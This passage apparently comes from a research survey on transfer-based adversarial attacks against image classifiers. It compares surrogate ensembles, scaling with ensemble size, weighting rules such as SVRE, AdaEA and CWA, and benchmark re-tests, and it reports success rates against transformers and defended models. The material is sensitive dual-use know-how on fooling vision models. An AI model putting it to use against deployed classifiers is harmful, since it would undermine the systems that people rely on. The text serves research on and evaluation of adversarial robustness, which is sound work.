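The first evidence that several surrogates help came from the 2016 study by Liu and colleagues. They used five networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five labelled correctly. For each image they picked a target class far in meaning from the correct one. They held out each network in turn, computed adversarial images on the other four with 100 steps of the Adam optimiser, and tested them on the one left out.

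Images computed on a single network almost never carried their target class to another. Success ranged from 0% to 4% across the 20 pairs. With four surrogates it rose on every held-out network:

| Held-out network | Targeted success with four surrogates |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 38% |
| VGG-16 | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% |

The ensemble images were more distorted than the single-network ones, with a root mean square deviation of about 30 against 23. Distortion probably does not explain the gain, because Liu and colleagues also tried larger distortions on single networks and saw no improvement in targeted transfer. Similarity between surrogates and targets may explain some of it. The three best results came when the held-out network was a ResNet, which left two other ResNets among the surrogates. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no network of the same family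 in the ensemble.

Many images failed even on the surrogates. Success rates on individual surrogates ranged from 63% to 99%, and the rate on VGG-16 was at least 97% whenever the ensemble included it. One might expect this pattern from probability fusion.

The ensemble also needed the steps. When Liu and colleagues computed targeted images in a single step, four surrogates transferred no better than one.

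Untargeted attacks had less room for improvement. When the images were computed on a single network, other networks labelled between 5% and 39% of them correctly. With four surrogates, the held-out network labelled at most 6% correctly, and the images were less distorted, at about 17 compared with 23. The absolute rates are a poor guide to current classifiers because the distortion limits were generous and the networks are old. With 100 images, a measured rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but the rise in targeted success from at most 4% to between 11% and 46% is too large and too consistent to be chance.

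### From one surrogate to four

The 2026 benchmark allows a similar comparison under a modern budget. Wang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone and on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together. All four surrogates are convolutional, so neither version of the attack used a transformer.

| Unseen transformer | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% |
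| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% |

Success more than doubled on every transformer, although the attacker added no transformer to the ensemble. With ten steps, adding three surrogates thus helped the attacker far more than increasing the number of steps from one to ten. The gain was much smaller on an adversarially trained model, where success rose only from 40.6% to 43.4%.

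The comparison has a weakness, because it changes both the number of surrogates and which ones they are. ResNet-50 might be an unusually poor surrogate for transformers, in which case one of the other three could have done better alone. Variety among surrogates may also matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues tested Ghost Networks too, which creates many variants of a network by randomly dropping parts of it and altering its internal connections. It reached only 18.2% on ViT and 41.5% on Visformer, and they attribute such results to the limited diversity among the variants.

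A better method can also make up for missing surrogates. Using ResNet-50 alone, variance tuning reached 31.9% on ViT, close to the four-model attack, but was 13 points behind it on Visformer. Maximin Expected Flatness, the strongest gradient-based method in the benchmark, looks for changes that still work when the image shifts slightly. From ResNet-50 alone, it reached 68.4% on ViT and 88.3% on Swin, well above the basic attack on four models. However, these methods compute many more gradients per step.

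In tests, adding more surrogates kept raising success, but by less. Zou and colleagues enlarged their ensemble from six models to eight, using momentum and random resizing, and average success over 17 targets rose from 66.4% to 72.0%. One of the two added surrogates, ConViT-B, was also a target. If success on it rose from the average of 66.4% to 100%, that alone would explain about 2 of the 5.6 points gained.

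The perturbation budget can matter as much as the ensemble. With four surrogates and momentum, Zou and colleagues' average success rate was about 43% at a budget of 8/255 and 64.6% at 16/255. Anyone comparing ensemble sizes across studies therefore has to check the budgets first.

### What the averages hide

The averages in Wang and colleagues' tables include the surrogate models. This favours ensembles, because each added surrogate gives the attack full access to one more of the models being averaged.

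For the untargeted momentum attack, the reported average success rate over 13 models and defences, which include the surrogates, rises from 38.3% with one surrogate to 66.8% with four. On the nine that neither attack used as surrogates, it rises from 27.7% to 52.2%. The ensemble's advantage is still about 24 points instead of 28, but its success rate on unseen targets is much lower than the reported average. Including the surrogate also understates the advantage of one step over ten plain steps, which is 2.6 points in the reported averages and 7 points without the surrogate.

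The effect is very large for targeted attacks. The basic ensemble attack, run for 300 steps, has a printed average of 26.2%. It scored about 99% on ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 and 40.4% on VGG-16, but no more than 0.9% on any transformer. Its average across the four transformers and five defences is 0.3%.

Liu and colleagues' 2016 experiment, which this failure seems to contradict, allowed far more distortion, and its held-out networks were all convolutional, like its surrogates. The new result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that steps and momentum alone do little for targeted transfer. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) introduced a method that plants the target class in many local regions of the image. In the same benchmark, this method reached 23.0% on ViT and 72.6% on Visformer with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. How the attacker computes the gradient can thus matter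 more than having several surrogates when a targeted attack is aimed at a different architecture.

### From one surrogate to 64

Most studies use only a handful of surrogates. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the 2016 study, drew surrogates at random to form ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. They ran targeted attacks on 100 images with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps, aiming for five classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), and tested the results on seven other classifiers from the Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt families.

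Success rose roughly in a straight line each time the number of surrogates doubled. For T surrogates they fit

attack success rate = α log T + C

The constant C sets the starting level and varies with the settings, the target class and the model. The slope α measures how much the attack gains from more surrogates. The team found that, for a given target class, α depends only on the architecture of the model under attack. However, seven classifiers from three families are weak evidence for a general rule.

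With logarithms to base 2, α is the gain in success rate each time the number of surrogates doubles. Suppose one surrogate gives 20% and each doubling adds 10 points. Two surrogates then give 30%, four give 40% and 64 give 80%. Going from 32 to 64 takes 32 new models and adds the same 10 points as the second model did. The formula therefore implies that the number of models has to grow exponentially for success to rise at a steady rate, which is less favourable to the attacker than the team's description of the success rate as converging exponentially.

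The formula cannot hold indefinitely. In the example, it gives 100% at 256 surrogates and an impossible 110% at 512. A straight line can only describe the middle of a curve that flattens as it approaches its ceiling. That ceiling may be below 100%, since for some images there may be no change within the budget that makes the model under attack predict the target class. In untargeted tests, success quickly reached 100% with larger budgets, so the team had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see a line.

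The attack method still makes a large difference under these settings. The team's main attack randomly alters the image's frequency content before each gradient calculation and searches for weaknesses that the surrogates share. When they replaced the frequency changes with ordinary momentum, success with "ship" as the target class fell from 62% to 36% on a Swin network and from 77% to 66% on a ResNeXt. The team also reports that adding surrogates improved results against defences, by more than 20% on adversarially trained models and more than 30% on DiffPure, which purifies images with a generative model.

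### When gradients cancel

The straight line appeared only with methods that reduce the disagreement between surrogates. The team measured the size of the average gradient in the ordinary momentum attack for ensembles of 1 to 30 models and found that it shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. They call this gradient conflict and conclude that it eventually stalls the attack.

The gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular, as the 2016 study found, so their average is shorter than the individual gradients even when the networks do not oppose one another. The average of T perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√T times as long as each of them, which is half the length for four surrogates and an eighth for 64.

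Even when the average gradient is short, the sign function moves every colour value by a full step, but that step helps less against each surrogate as the ensemble grows. If the gradient entries are independent and follow the same bell curve, the sign of the average matches a given surrogate's sign for 67% of colour values in an ensemble of four. In an ensemble of 64 it matches for 54%, only slightly better than chance, and each step lowers that surrogate's loss by about an eighth as much as a step aimed at it alone. With a fixed number of steps, an attack on a large ensemble can therefore fail to fool many of the surrogates.

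The momentum attack's success on the target models also kept rising as the team added surrogates, so "standstill" is too strong a word for the results. The rise was smaller than with the other methods and did not follow the line. Plain averaging loses much of the benefit of a large ensemble, but the experiment does not show that it makes a large ensemble worse than a small one.

### How far the scaling result reaches

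With 100 images per target class, the margin of error on a single success rate is up to about 10 percentage points either way. The fitted lines typically differ from the measured rates by 5 to 6 points. With errors of that size, the true curve could bend gradually, and seven ensemble sizes are too few to locate the bend. The team also notes that results for small ensembles varied widely with the choice of models. The formula therefore describes an average over many possible ensembles, and an attacker with four particular surrogates may do much better or worse than it predicts.

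Many of the 64 surrogates are also similar to one another. Eight are RegNets, seven are VGG networks, six are EfficientNets, five are ResNets, and five are ordinary vision transformers, so these five families make up nearly half the ensemble. Another VGG network probably adds less than the first model of a new design. Random selection includes both kinds of addition, so the slope depends on this particular collection as well as on the number of models.

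Training data is a larger uncertainty. The surrogates and targets were all trained on ImageNet, and the team acknowledges that they are not independent samples from all possible classifiers. Networks trained on the same photographs may come to rely on the same details, and an attack that averages over many of them can find only details that a classifier trained on other data doesn't use. Each doubling could bring a smaller gain against a private classifier with its own photographs and categories, and these experiments don't measure how much smaller.

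## Rules for combining the models, and independent re-tests

Loss fusion, logit fusion and probability fusion usually give every surrogate the same weight at every step. Because the surrogates' gradients agree only slightly more often than chance, several teams have designed rules that treat the models unequally, and they report gains over equal weights. Comparisons under shared settings have found much smaller gains, and in some cases worse results than equal weights.

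### SVRE: a trial run before each step

*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced SVRE, an attack that adapts a technique from neural network training. Training often estimates a gradient from a few random examples, which is fast but noisy. The technique reduces the noise by occasionally computing a gradient over a larger batch. SVRE treats the surrogates as the batch.

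At each step, the attacker computes the gradient g of the whole ensemble at the current image xₙ and copies the image to make a trial image z. Each trial step draws one surrogate k at random and uses the corrected gradient

g̃ = g + (∇ₓLₖ(z) − ∇ₓLₖ(xₙ))

The term in brackets is the change in that surrogate's gradient since the trial run began. Suppose the ensemble's gradient for one colour value is +0.13, and the drawn surrogate's gradient was +0.9 at the start and is +0.7 now. Adding the surrogate's change to the ensemble's gradient gives a corrected gradient of 0.13 − 0.2 = −0.07. The surrogate's own gradient would still push the colour value up, but the corrected gradient pushes it slightly down.

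The trial image moves with momentum, in steps of 1.6. After the last trial step, the attacker discards the trial image, adds the trial run's total of corrected gradients to the main momentum total, and moves the real image once. With four surrogates, Xiong and colleagues used 16 trial steps, each requiring two gradient calculations. Each step of the main attack therefore takes 4 + 32 = 36 gradient calculations instead of 4.

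Both tests used 1,000 images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps. In the first, each of four convolutional networks was held out in turn and the other three were attacked. In the second, all four were attacked and success was measured on three adversarially trained networks. The table gives average untargeted success rates in per cent.

| Base attack | Held-out network: equal weights | Held-out network: SVRE | Adversarially trained: equal weights | Adversarially trained: SVRE |
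|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 62.8 | 79.0 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Momentum | 84.1 | 93.6 | 44.0 | 54.2 |
| Blurred gradients | 86.0 | 91.3 | 67.1 | 84.4 |
| Blurring, random resizing and rescaled brightness | 97.1 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 97.4 |

SVRE also raised average success on nine further defences, from 48.8% to 56.0% with momentum and from 89.8% to 93.6% with the strongest base attack. These are the method's best results, and the targets were favourable because the adversarially trained networks are versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, whose ordinary versions were among the surrogates.

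Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. When Xiong and colleagues increased the equal-weight momentum attack's steps to use up to the same 360 gradient calculations, its success on the adversarially trained networks fell. The trial run could still help for a reason unrelated to disagreement between models. With a single surrogate, the correction cancels out and SVRE becomes an ordinary look-ahead, much like the one Wang, Chen and colleagues used in 2022 to improve an attack on one network.

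### AdaEA: weights that depend on each model's contribution

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, give more weight to surrogates whose gradients also work on the other surrogates. At every step of their attack, AdaEA, the attacker moves a copy of the image along each surrogate's gradient separately and runs all the surrogates on each copy. If sₖᵢ is the loss of surrogate k after a move along the gradient of surrogate i, the score of surrogate i among K models is

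ρᵢ = β / (K − 1) · Σₖ≠ᵢ (sₖᵢ / sₖₖ)

The fraction compares the losses that surrogate i's gradient and model k's own gradient produce on model k. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and a larger β makes the weights more unequal. Suppose the fractions average 0.6 for one surrogate and 0.5 for another. With the team's setting of β = 10, their scores are 6 and 5, so the first gets about 2.7 times the weight of the second.

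AdaEA also has a filter for conflicting gradients. At each pixel, a surrogate's gradient is a vector with one entry for each of the three colours, and the filter compares the directions of these vectors across surrogates. Where their average similarity is −0.3 or lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, the filter sets the combined gradient to zero. Without momentum, the pixel then doesn't change in that step. The average similarity of four vectors cannot be lower than −1/3, so with four surrogates the filter acts only where the gradients almost cancel out, as when two point towards a brighter pixel and two towards a darker one.

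The main experiment used a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps without momentum. Two surrogates were convolutional (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3) and two were small transformers. On eight other networks, the average success rates were:

| Data set | Equal weights | SVRE | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6% | 29.4% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8% | 66.2% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 46.4% | 46.4% | 49.4% |

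AdaEA gained 18.5 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in 10 categories, but only 3.0 on ImageNet, which is closer to what most of the other studies test. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, AdaEA's weights alone added 12.5 points, its filter alone added 15.1, and the two together added 17.5, so their effects largely overlap.

The team also attacked defended classifiers on CIFAR-10. Against six defences that process the image before classification, AdaEA raised average success from 38.3% to 46.2%. Against three adversarially trained networks, it raised success from 0.6% to 0.9%, and the best combination with another method reached 2.4%. Two of these three networks are versions of Inception-v3, which was also a surrogate, although Chen, Yin and colleagues say that their surrogates had totally different architectures from these networks. Their budget was half as large as the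 SVRE paper's, which made their test harder in that respect.

SVRE did poorly in the same experiments, which are an early re-test of it by another team. It gained 0.01 points on ImageNet, and with momentum on CIFAR-10 it fell 14 points below equal weights. The re-test may not have been fair, because Chen, Yin and colleagues report four inner updates as SVRE's default, whereas Xiong and colleagues used four per surrogate, or 16 in total.

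Both teams also chose settings based on results from the target models. Chen, Yin and colleagues set β and the filter's threshold to the values that gave the highest average success on those models. Xiong and colleagues found that success on the adversarially trained networks peaked at about 16 trial steps. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot make these choices. A larger β raised success on transformers and lowered it on convolutional networks, so the right value depends on the target's architecture, which the attacker may not know.

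### CWA: flat regions near every model's optimum

The common weakness attack, or CWA, comes from a different team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. They write the objective so that a lower value means a stronger attack, and approximate it for each model i around pᵢ, the point nearest to x at which it reaches a minimum:

Lᵢ(x) ≈ Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

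Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the objective curves around that point. The second term stays small if the objective is flat there or if x lies close to pᵢ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore look for an image that is in a flat region and close to every surrogate's optimum, which they call a common weakness.

At each step, the attacker first moves the image by a fifteenth of the budget in the direction that weakens the attack. Then, for each surrogate in turn, the attacker computes the gradient, divides it by its length, and updates the image along it. Finally, the attacker puts the total movement from the start of the step into a momentum formula, which determines the actual change to the image.

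The detour in the wrong direction favours flat regions, where a small displacement barely weakens the attack. Because the attack visits the surrogates in turn, it computes each one's gradient on an image that the previous surrogates have already changed. The total movement therefore also depends on how one model's gradient changes as the image moves along another's. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that, for very small updates, this pushes the image towards points where the models' gradients are more alike.

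The attack's updates have a length of 50, which spread over 150,528 colour values is a typical change of 0.13 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly double the whole budget of 0.063, so clipping cuts off much of the movement, and the derivation is only a loose guide to what the attack does in practice. The method takes about twice the computation of the equal-weight momentum attack.

The main test used a budget of 16/255, ten steps and six surrogates: four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models (a ResNet-50 and a small transformer called XCiT-S12). The 31 targets included eight adversarially trained networks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that CWA with momentum beat the equal-weight version by 30 points on the strongest defences. On XCiT-L12, a larger robust relative of XCiT-S12, success rose from about 20% to about 70%. No other result in this literature is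 stronger evidence for using a sophisticated rule.

An appendix reports a repeat of the test with only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, in which most of the advantage on robust models disappears. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Target | Equal weights with momentum | CWA with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight adversarially trained networks | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 77.6 | 87.9 |
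| ViT-B/16 | 52.9 | 46.6 |
| Swin-S | 60.3 | 58.2 |
| MaxViT-T | 61.6 | 54.5 |

CWA still helped on the convolutional network, but it did worse than equal weights on all three transformers. It also did much worse against NRP, a purification defence, where success dropped from 77.0% to 38.6%.

The paper's most striking results against defences should also be read with caution. Combined with another attack that alters the image's frequency content, CWA succeeded 100% of the time against four defences that transform the image or add randomness, and 97.5% of the time against DiffPure. But all five defences protected a ResNet-50, an architecture also included among the surrogates. Even the equal-weight momentum attack computed on ordinary ResNets succeeded at least 96.7% of the time against the first four.

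### The 2026 re-run with four surrogates

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tested these rules under the same conditions, with ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. The benchmark included SMER, which attacks the surrogates one at a time in random order and uses reinforcement learning to decide how much weight to give each one. The published averages include the surrogates, so the last column averages only the four transformers and five defences that no attack used.

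| Rule | Printed average (13 models and defences) | Average on the nine unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% |

Only AdaEA did better than equal weights, by 0.3 points in the printed average. Nearly all of that gain came from one denoising defence, HGD, where AdaEA succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 63.0% for equal weights. On the four transformers, AdaEA was slightly behind. A single success rate measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of up to about 3 points, so the differences between equal weights, SVRE, AdaEA and SMER could easily be noise. The 9-point loss with CWA on unseen targets is too large to be noise.

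The paper's text nevertheless concludes that "Simple equal-weight averaging is suboptimal" and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform it. The table barely supports this for AdaEA and contradicts it for the other three.

None of the rules made a difference on the adversarially trained model. Success there ranged from 43.0% to 43.9%.

CWA's poor transfer in the benchmark is consistent with its developers' appendix, where CWA also reduced transfer from ordinary convolutional surrogates to transformers, though by less. The developers used steps twice as large as the benchmark's standard of 1.6, which may explain some of the gap. CWA also succeeded on only 87.1% of images on ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, compared with at least 99.9% on the other three. Large updates that use the models in turn could overwrite the progress made on an earlier model.

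SVRE's result is harder to reconcile with the 9.5-point gain that Xiong and colleagues measured with the same base attack, budget and number of steps. Their held-out targets were convolutional networks closely related to the surrogates, while the benchmark's unseen models are transformers and defended classifiers. The gain may be real but not extend to these models.

### Ensembles made from one network

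An attacker who has only one good surrogate, or who wants variety without training several networks from scratch, can derive many networks from a single one.

Ghost Networks randomly alters a trained network each time the attacker runs it, so it needs no extra training and takes the least compute of these methods. LGV trains the network further at a high learning rate, which keeps the weights moving instead of settling, and saves copies along the way. The attacker then attacks the copies one after another in random order.

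More Bayesian Attack, or MBA, treats the network's weights as uncertain. Many different settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well, and a probability distribution, called the posterior, describes how plausible each one is. MBA approximates this distribution with a single round of fine-tuning, draws M sets of weights w₁ to w_M from it, and looks for the image x′ that maximises the average loss

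(1/M) Σₘ L(x′, y; wₘ)

Its developers reported an average success rate on ImageNet about 19 points above that of earlier methods.

A doctoral thesis by Gubri explains the reasoning behind such methods. The attacker does not know the target's weights but can treat them as a random draw from a distribution, so it makes sense to compute the attack on other draws from that distribution. Training many networks independently would provide these draws but would take a lot of computation. Gubri approximates them with a Bayesian training method called cSGLD, which cut the training computation by almost 80%. The thesis reports gains of up to 83.2 points across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The argument is most convincing when the target has the surrogate's architecture and similar training data, because otherwise the target's weights do not come from the distribution that the attacker samples.

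*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (Li, 2025) builds its ensemble from checkpoints, the versions of a network saved at different points in ordinary training. The method scores them using a gap in accuracy and prefers those that have overfitted less. With only 5,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, it reached an average success rate of 98.4%. That is impressive for so little data, but AdaEA's results show that large gains on CIFAR-10 can shrink greatly on ImageNet.

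The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes Ghost Networks, LGV and MBA in the same table as the combining rules. According to the caption, every attack used all four surrogates, but Ghost Networks and LGV almost certainly used ResNet-50 alone. Ghost Networks succeeded on 99.3% of images on ResNet-50 and only 51.6% on Inception-v3. An attack with full access to Inception-v3's gradients should not fail on half the images, and combining the models with equal weights succeeded on 99.5% of images there. LGV reached only 80.6% on Inception-v3.

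MBA is less clear, since it succeeded on at least 96.5% of images on all four networks. Wang and colleagues do describe it as sampling from the posterior of a single surrogate, so it probably used one architecture too. On that reading, the momentum attack on ResNet-50 is the right baseline for all three methods:

| Attack from one network | Printed average | Average on the nine unseen |
|---|---|---|
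| Momentum only | 38.3% | 27.7% |
| Ghost Networks | 43.9% | 30.1% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| MBA | 74.1% | 63.0% |

LGV and MBA are then much stronger than they appear when compared with the four-model attacks. Success on unseen targets rose by about 17 points with LGV and 35 with MBA, but very little with Ghost Networks. MBA also beat the equal-weight attack on four different architectures by almost 11 points.

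MBA's advantage may not come from having many sampled networks, because fine-tuning also changes the network they are sampled from. Another method in the benchmark, Distribution Relevant Attack, suggests that fine-tuning can matter a lot. It fine-tunes a single network so that its gradients better match the distribution of images in each class. Using a fine-tuned ResNet-50, it averaged 82.2% on the nine unseen targets and reached 70.8% on the adversarially trained model, where the four-model attack with equal weights reached 43.4%. In this benchmark, improving the surrogates helped far more than improving the rules for combining them.

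### Changing the surrogates during the attack

Two approaches from 2025 vary the surrogates during the attack. Yang and colleagues draw four of 20 networks at random for each step, without trying to identify the best ones, and use momentum to average over many networks. With a momentum factor of 1, the running total after ten steps combines 40 gradients from about 18 different networks on average.

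*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, 2025) adds randomness inside each vision transformer in the surrogate ensemble, so that the same image produces more varied gradients. There must be enough randomness to change the surrogates without damaging them. To find a suitable amount, the method computes adversarial images on one altered transformer and tests them on the other surrogates, which stand in for the unknown target. Better transfer to those surrogates indicates a better setting.

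AdaEA uses a similar test to set its weights. Both methods use the other surrogates as stand-ins for the target, which is useful only to the extent that the target resembles them. For instance, if an attack transfers among several ordinary transformers, that is little evidence that it will fool an adversarially trained network.

### Using queries to adjust the weights

An attacker who can send images to the target can use its outputs to decide how to weight the surrogates. The attacker computes an image on the surrogates and submits it. If the attack fails, the attacker changes the weights, computes a new image and tries again. These methods are not pure transfer attacks, but they are designed to need far fewer queries than an attack that estimates the target's gradient. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) presents one such method, BASES.

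*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier tests of such methods were too optimistic. Its benchmark has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The homogeneous settings use surrogates similar to the target, the heterogeneous settings use surrogates from different families, and a third group has robust targets. The benchmark also includes baselines that never use the target's outputs to refine the attack.

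Brau and colleagues list eight published methods that use surrogate models. Six originally used three or four surrogates, one used ten, and BASES used 20. A method with a large pool can appear to have a better combination rule when its advantage comes from having more surrogates, so a comparison needs to give every method the same pool.

The existing methods did worse than the baselines in all the scenarios. Refining the attack with queries never improved on simple averaging. It worked better to keep the weights fixed and query the target only to check whether the attack had succeeded.

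This simple strategy has an advantage over a transfer attack that submits a single image, because the attacker can check for success during the attack and stop at the first one instead of guessing the right number of steps. Earlier papers may therefore have credited their weight adjustments with gains that came from having several attempts.

Brau and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the choice of surrogates. Success was high when the surrogates resembled the target and dropped sharply when they came from other model families. Attacks on robust models remained an open problem. Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between surrogates and target explains most of the gains that earlier papers attributed to their algorithms. The comparison of query methods does not directly settle whether SVRE or AdaEA improves on equal weights, but it suggests the same conclusion as the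 2026 re-run.

An earlier benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, also found that some transfer methods needed more thorough evaluation. Developers of a new method look for settings where it works, while a shared benchmark tests every method under the same conditions. Benchmarks are therefore a better guide to typical performance, although they can miss special cases where a method is useful.

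### When a better rule might still help

The number of surrogates could be one such case, because the average gradient agrees less with each model as the ensemble grows, so a better rule has more to correct. The rule may therefore matter little for a typical ensemble but much more for one with dozens of models. This would reconcile the 2026 re-run with the scaling experiments, where plain averaging gained less from extra models than other methods did. However, the re-run and the scaling experiments also differ in their targets, budgets and aims. A proper test would compare SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and equal weights on the same pool as it grows from four to 64 models.

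Variety among the surrogates has more direct evidence behind it. Chen, Yin and colleagues changed the mix of models in AdaEA's ensemble on CIFAR-10 and measured success on three convolutional networks and three transformers:

| Surrogates | Gain on convolutional targets | Gain on transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional | 5.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Three transformers | −0.1 points | 3.0 points |
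| Two of each | 11.2 points | 26.6 points |

AdaEA helped most by far when the ensemble combined convolutional networks and transformers. The 2026 re-run used four ordinary convolutional networks as surrogates, a setting where AdaEA had shown smaller gains in its developers' own tests. Gains from mixed ensembles were not always large, though. On ImageNet, an ensemble with two surrogates from each family gained only about 5 points on transformers and 1 on convolutional networks.

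The CWA experiments suggest that mixing ordinary and robust surrogates matters even more. Adding two robust surrogates raised CWA's success rate on XCiT-L12 from 18.2% to about 70%, but raised the equal-weight attack's only from 16.3% to about 20%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain that with equal weights, the four ordinary ResNets overwhelm the information from the one surrogate that resembles the target.

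Much of CWA's benefit may come from rescaling each surrogate's gradient. Comparing CWA with an ordinary average of rescaled gradients, without the trial step or the visits to each surrogate in turn, would show whether the rest of CWA justifies its extra computation.

Qian and colleagues also combined ordinary and robust surrogates. Their lightweight ensemble, described in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), contains a standard, a weakly robust and a robust model. An attacker who suspects the target is adversarially trained therefore has good reason to include a robust surrogate and to choose a combining rule that preserves its influence. If all the surrogates are ordinary convolutional networks, equal weights with momentum are about as good as the alternatives and take a ninth of SVRE's computation.

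## Why success differs between architectures

An attack can succeed on one unseen network and fail on another even when the surrogates, the budget and the number of steps stay the same. Researchers usually study these differences by computing adversarial images on one surrogate at a time and testing them on several targets. The results form a transfer matrix, with one row per surrogate and one column per target.

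### Reading a transfer matrix

The matrix below comes from untargeted attacks that Liu and colleagues ran on 100 images in 2016, with a root mean square deviation of about 23. Each figure is the percentage of images the target still labelled correctly after the attack, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
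| ResNet-152 | 0 | 13 | 18 | 19 | 11 |
| ResNet-101 | 19 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| ResNet-50 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 21 | 18 |
| VGG-16 | 22 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39 | 38 | 34 | 19 | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal come from white-box attacks, where the surrogate and target are the same network. Each row shows how well a network works as a surrogate, and each column shows how easily a network is fooled as a target.

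Transfer is asymmetric. Images computed on VGG-16 left GoogLeNet with 5% accuracy, but images computed on GoogLeNet left VGG-16 with 19%. Images computed on GoogLeNet left ResNet-152 with 39% accuracy, while those computed on ResNet-152 left GoogLeNet with 11%. GoogLeNet was the worst surrogate, leaving the other networks with 32.5% accuracy on average, and also the easiest target, keeping only 11.5%.

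The best surrogate for a network was not always one from the same family. ResNet-50 still correctly classified 17% of the adversarial images generated on VGG-16, compared with 18% of those from ResNet-152 and 21% of those from ResNet-101. A one-point gap is not meaningful with 100 images, but if a shared design determined transfer, images from the two ResNets should have fooled ResNet-50 much more often than those from VGG-16.

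The transfer matrix also depends on the attack. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a single gradient step at about the same distortion. The other networks then averaged 21.5% accuracy on images made with GoogLeNet, almost the same as for images made with ResNet-50. GoogLeNet's weakness as a surrogate came largely from the repeated steps, which suggests that the optimiser had overfitted to it.

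### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Awad and colleagues tested both directions with one attack in December 2025. They used momentum together with integrated gradients, a method that averages the surrogate's gradient over 20 copies of the image at increasing brightness. The budget was 16/255 and the test set had 2,000 ImageNet images. The surrogates were three small convolutional networks (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2) and one small transformer, ViT-Tiny. The targets were seven larger convolutional networks and ViT-Base. For networks with ordinary training, their full results give these averages:

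| Surrogate and target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 77.5% | 27.3% | 65% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 83.8% | 52.4% | 37% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 77.5% | 41.1% | 47% |
| Transformer to transformer | 83.8% | 33.9% | 60% |

Attacks transfer better within an architecture family than between families, and somewhat better from the transformer to convolutional networks than in the other direction. The experiments include only one source transformer and one target transformer, so this asymmetry could be specific to ViT-Tiny or ViT-Base.

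Differences within a family can be larger than the gap between families. On images from ViT-Tiny, MobileNetV3-Large was 26% accurate and EfficientNetV2-L was 59% accurate, although both targets are convolutional. Closely related models were especially vulnerable to one another. Images from DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201 to 8% accuracy, compared with 27% for MobileNetV2. However, EfficientNet-B0 was more effective against MobileNetV3-Large (5%) than against the larger EfficientNet-B7 (14%). Awad and colleagues point out that MobileNetV3 shares design elements with EfficientNet, so family names are only a rough guide to similarity.

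In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found the same gap in one direction, from a convolutional network to transformers. A momentum attack generated on ResNet-50 succeeded on 37% to 58% of images against other convolutional networks but on only 14% to 28% against transformers. OPS, a stronger attack that averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, almost closes this gap. From the same surrogate, it succeeded on 90.6% of images against ViT and 96.3% against Swin.

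In the other direction, Wang and colleagues used only attacks designed for transformers. Adaptive Token Tuning, which rescales the gradients in each layer of a transformer and drops some patches, fooled four convolutional networks on an average of 70% of images and three other transformers on 75%, so the target's family made little difference. But the benchmark doesn't include a plain momentum attack on ViT, so its results can't separate the surrogate's contribution from the attack's.

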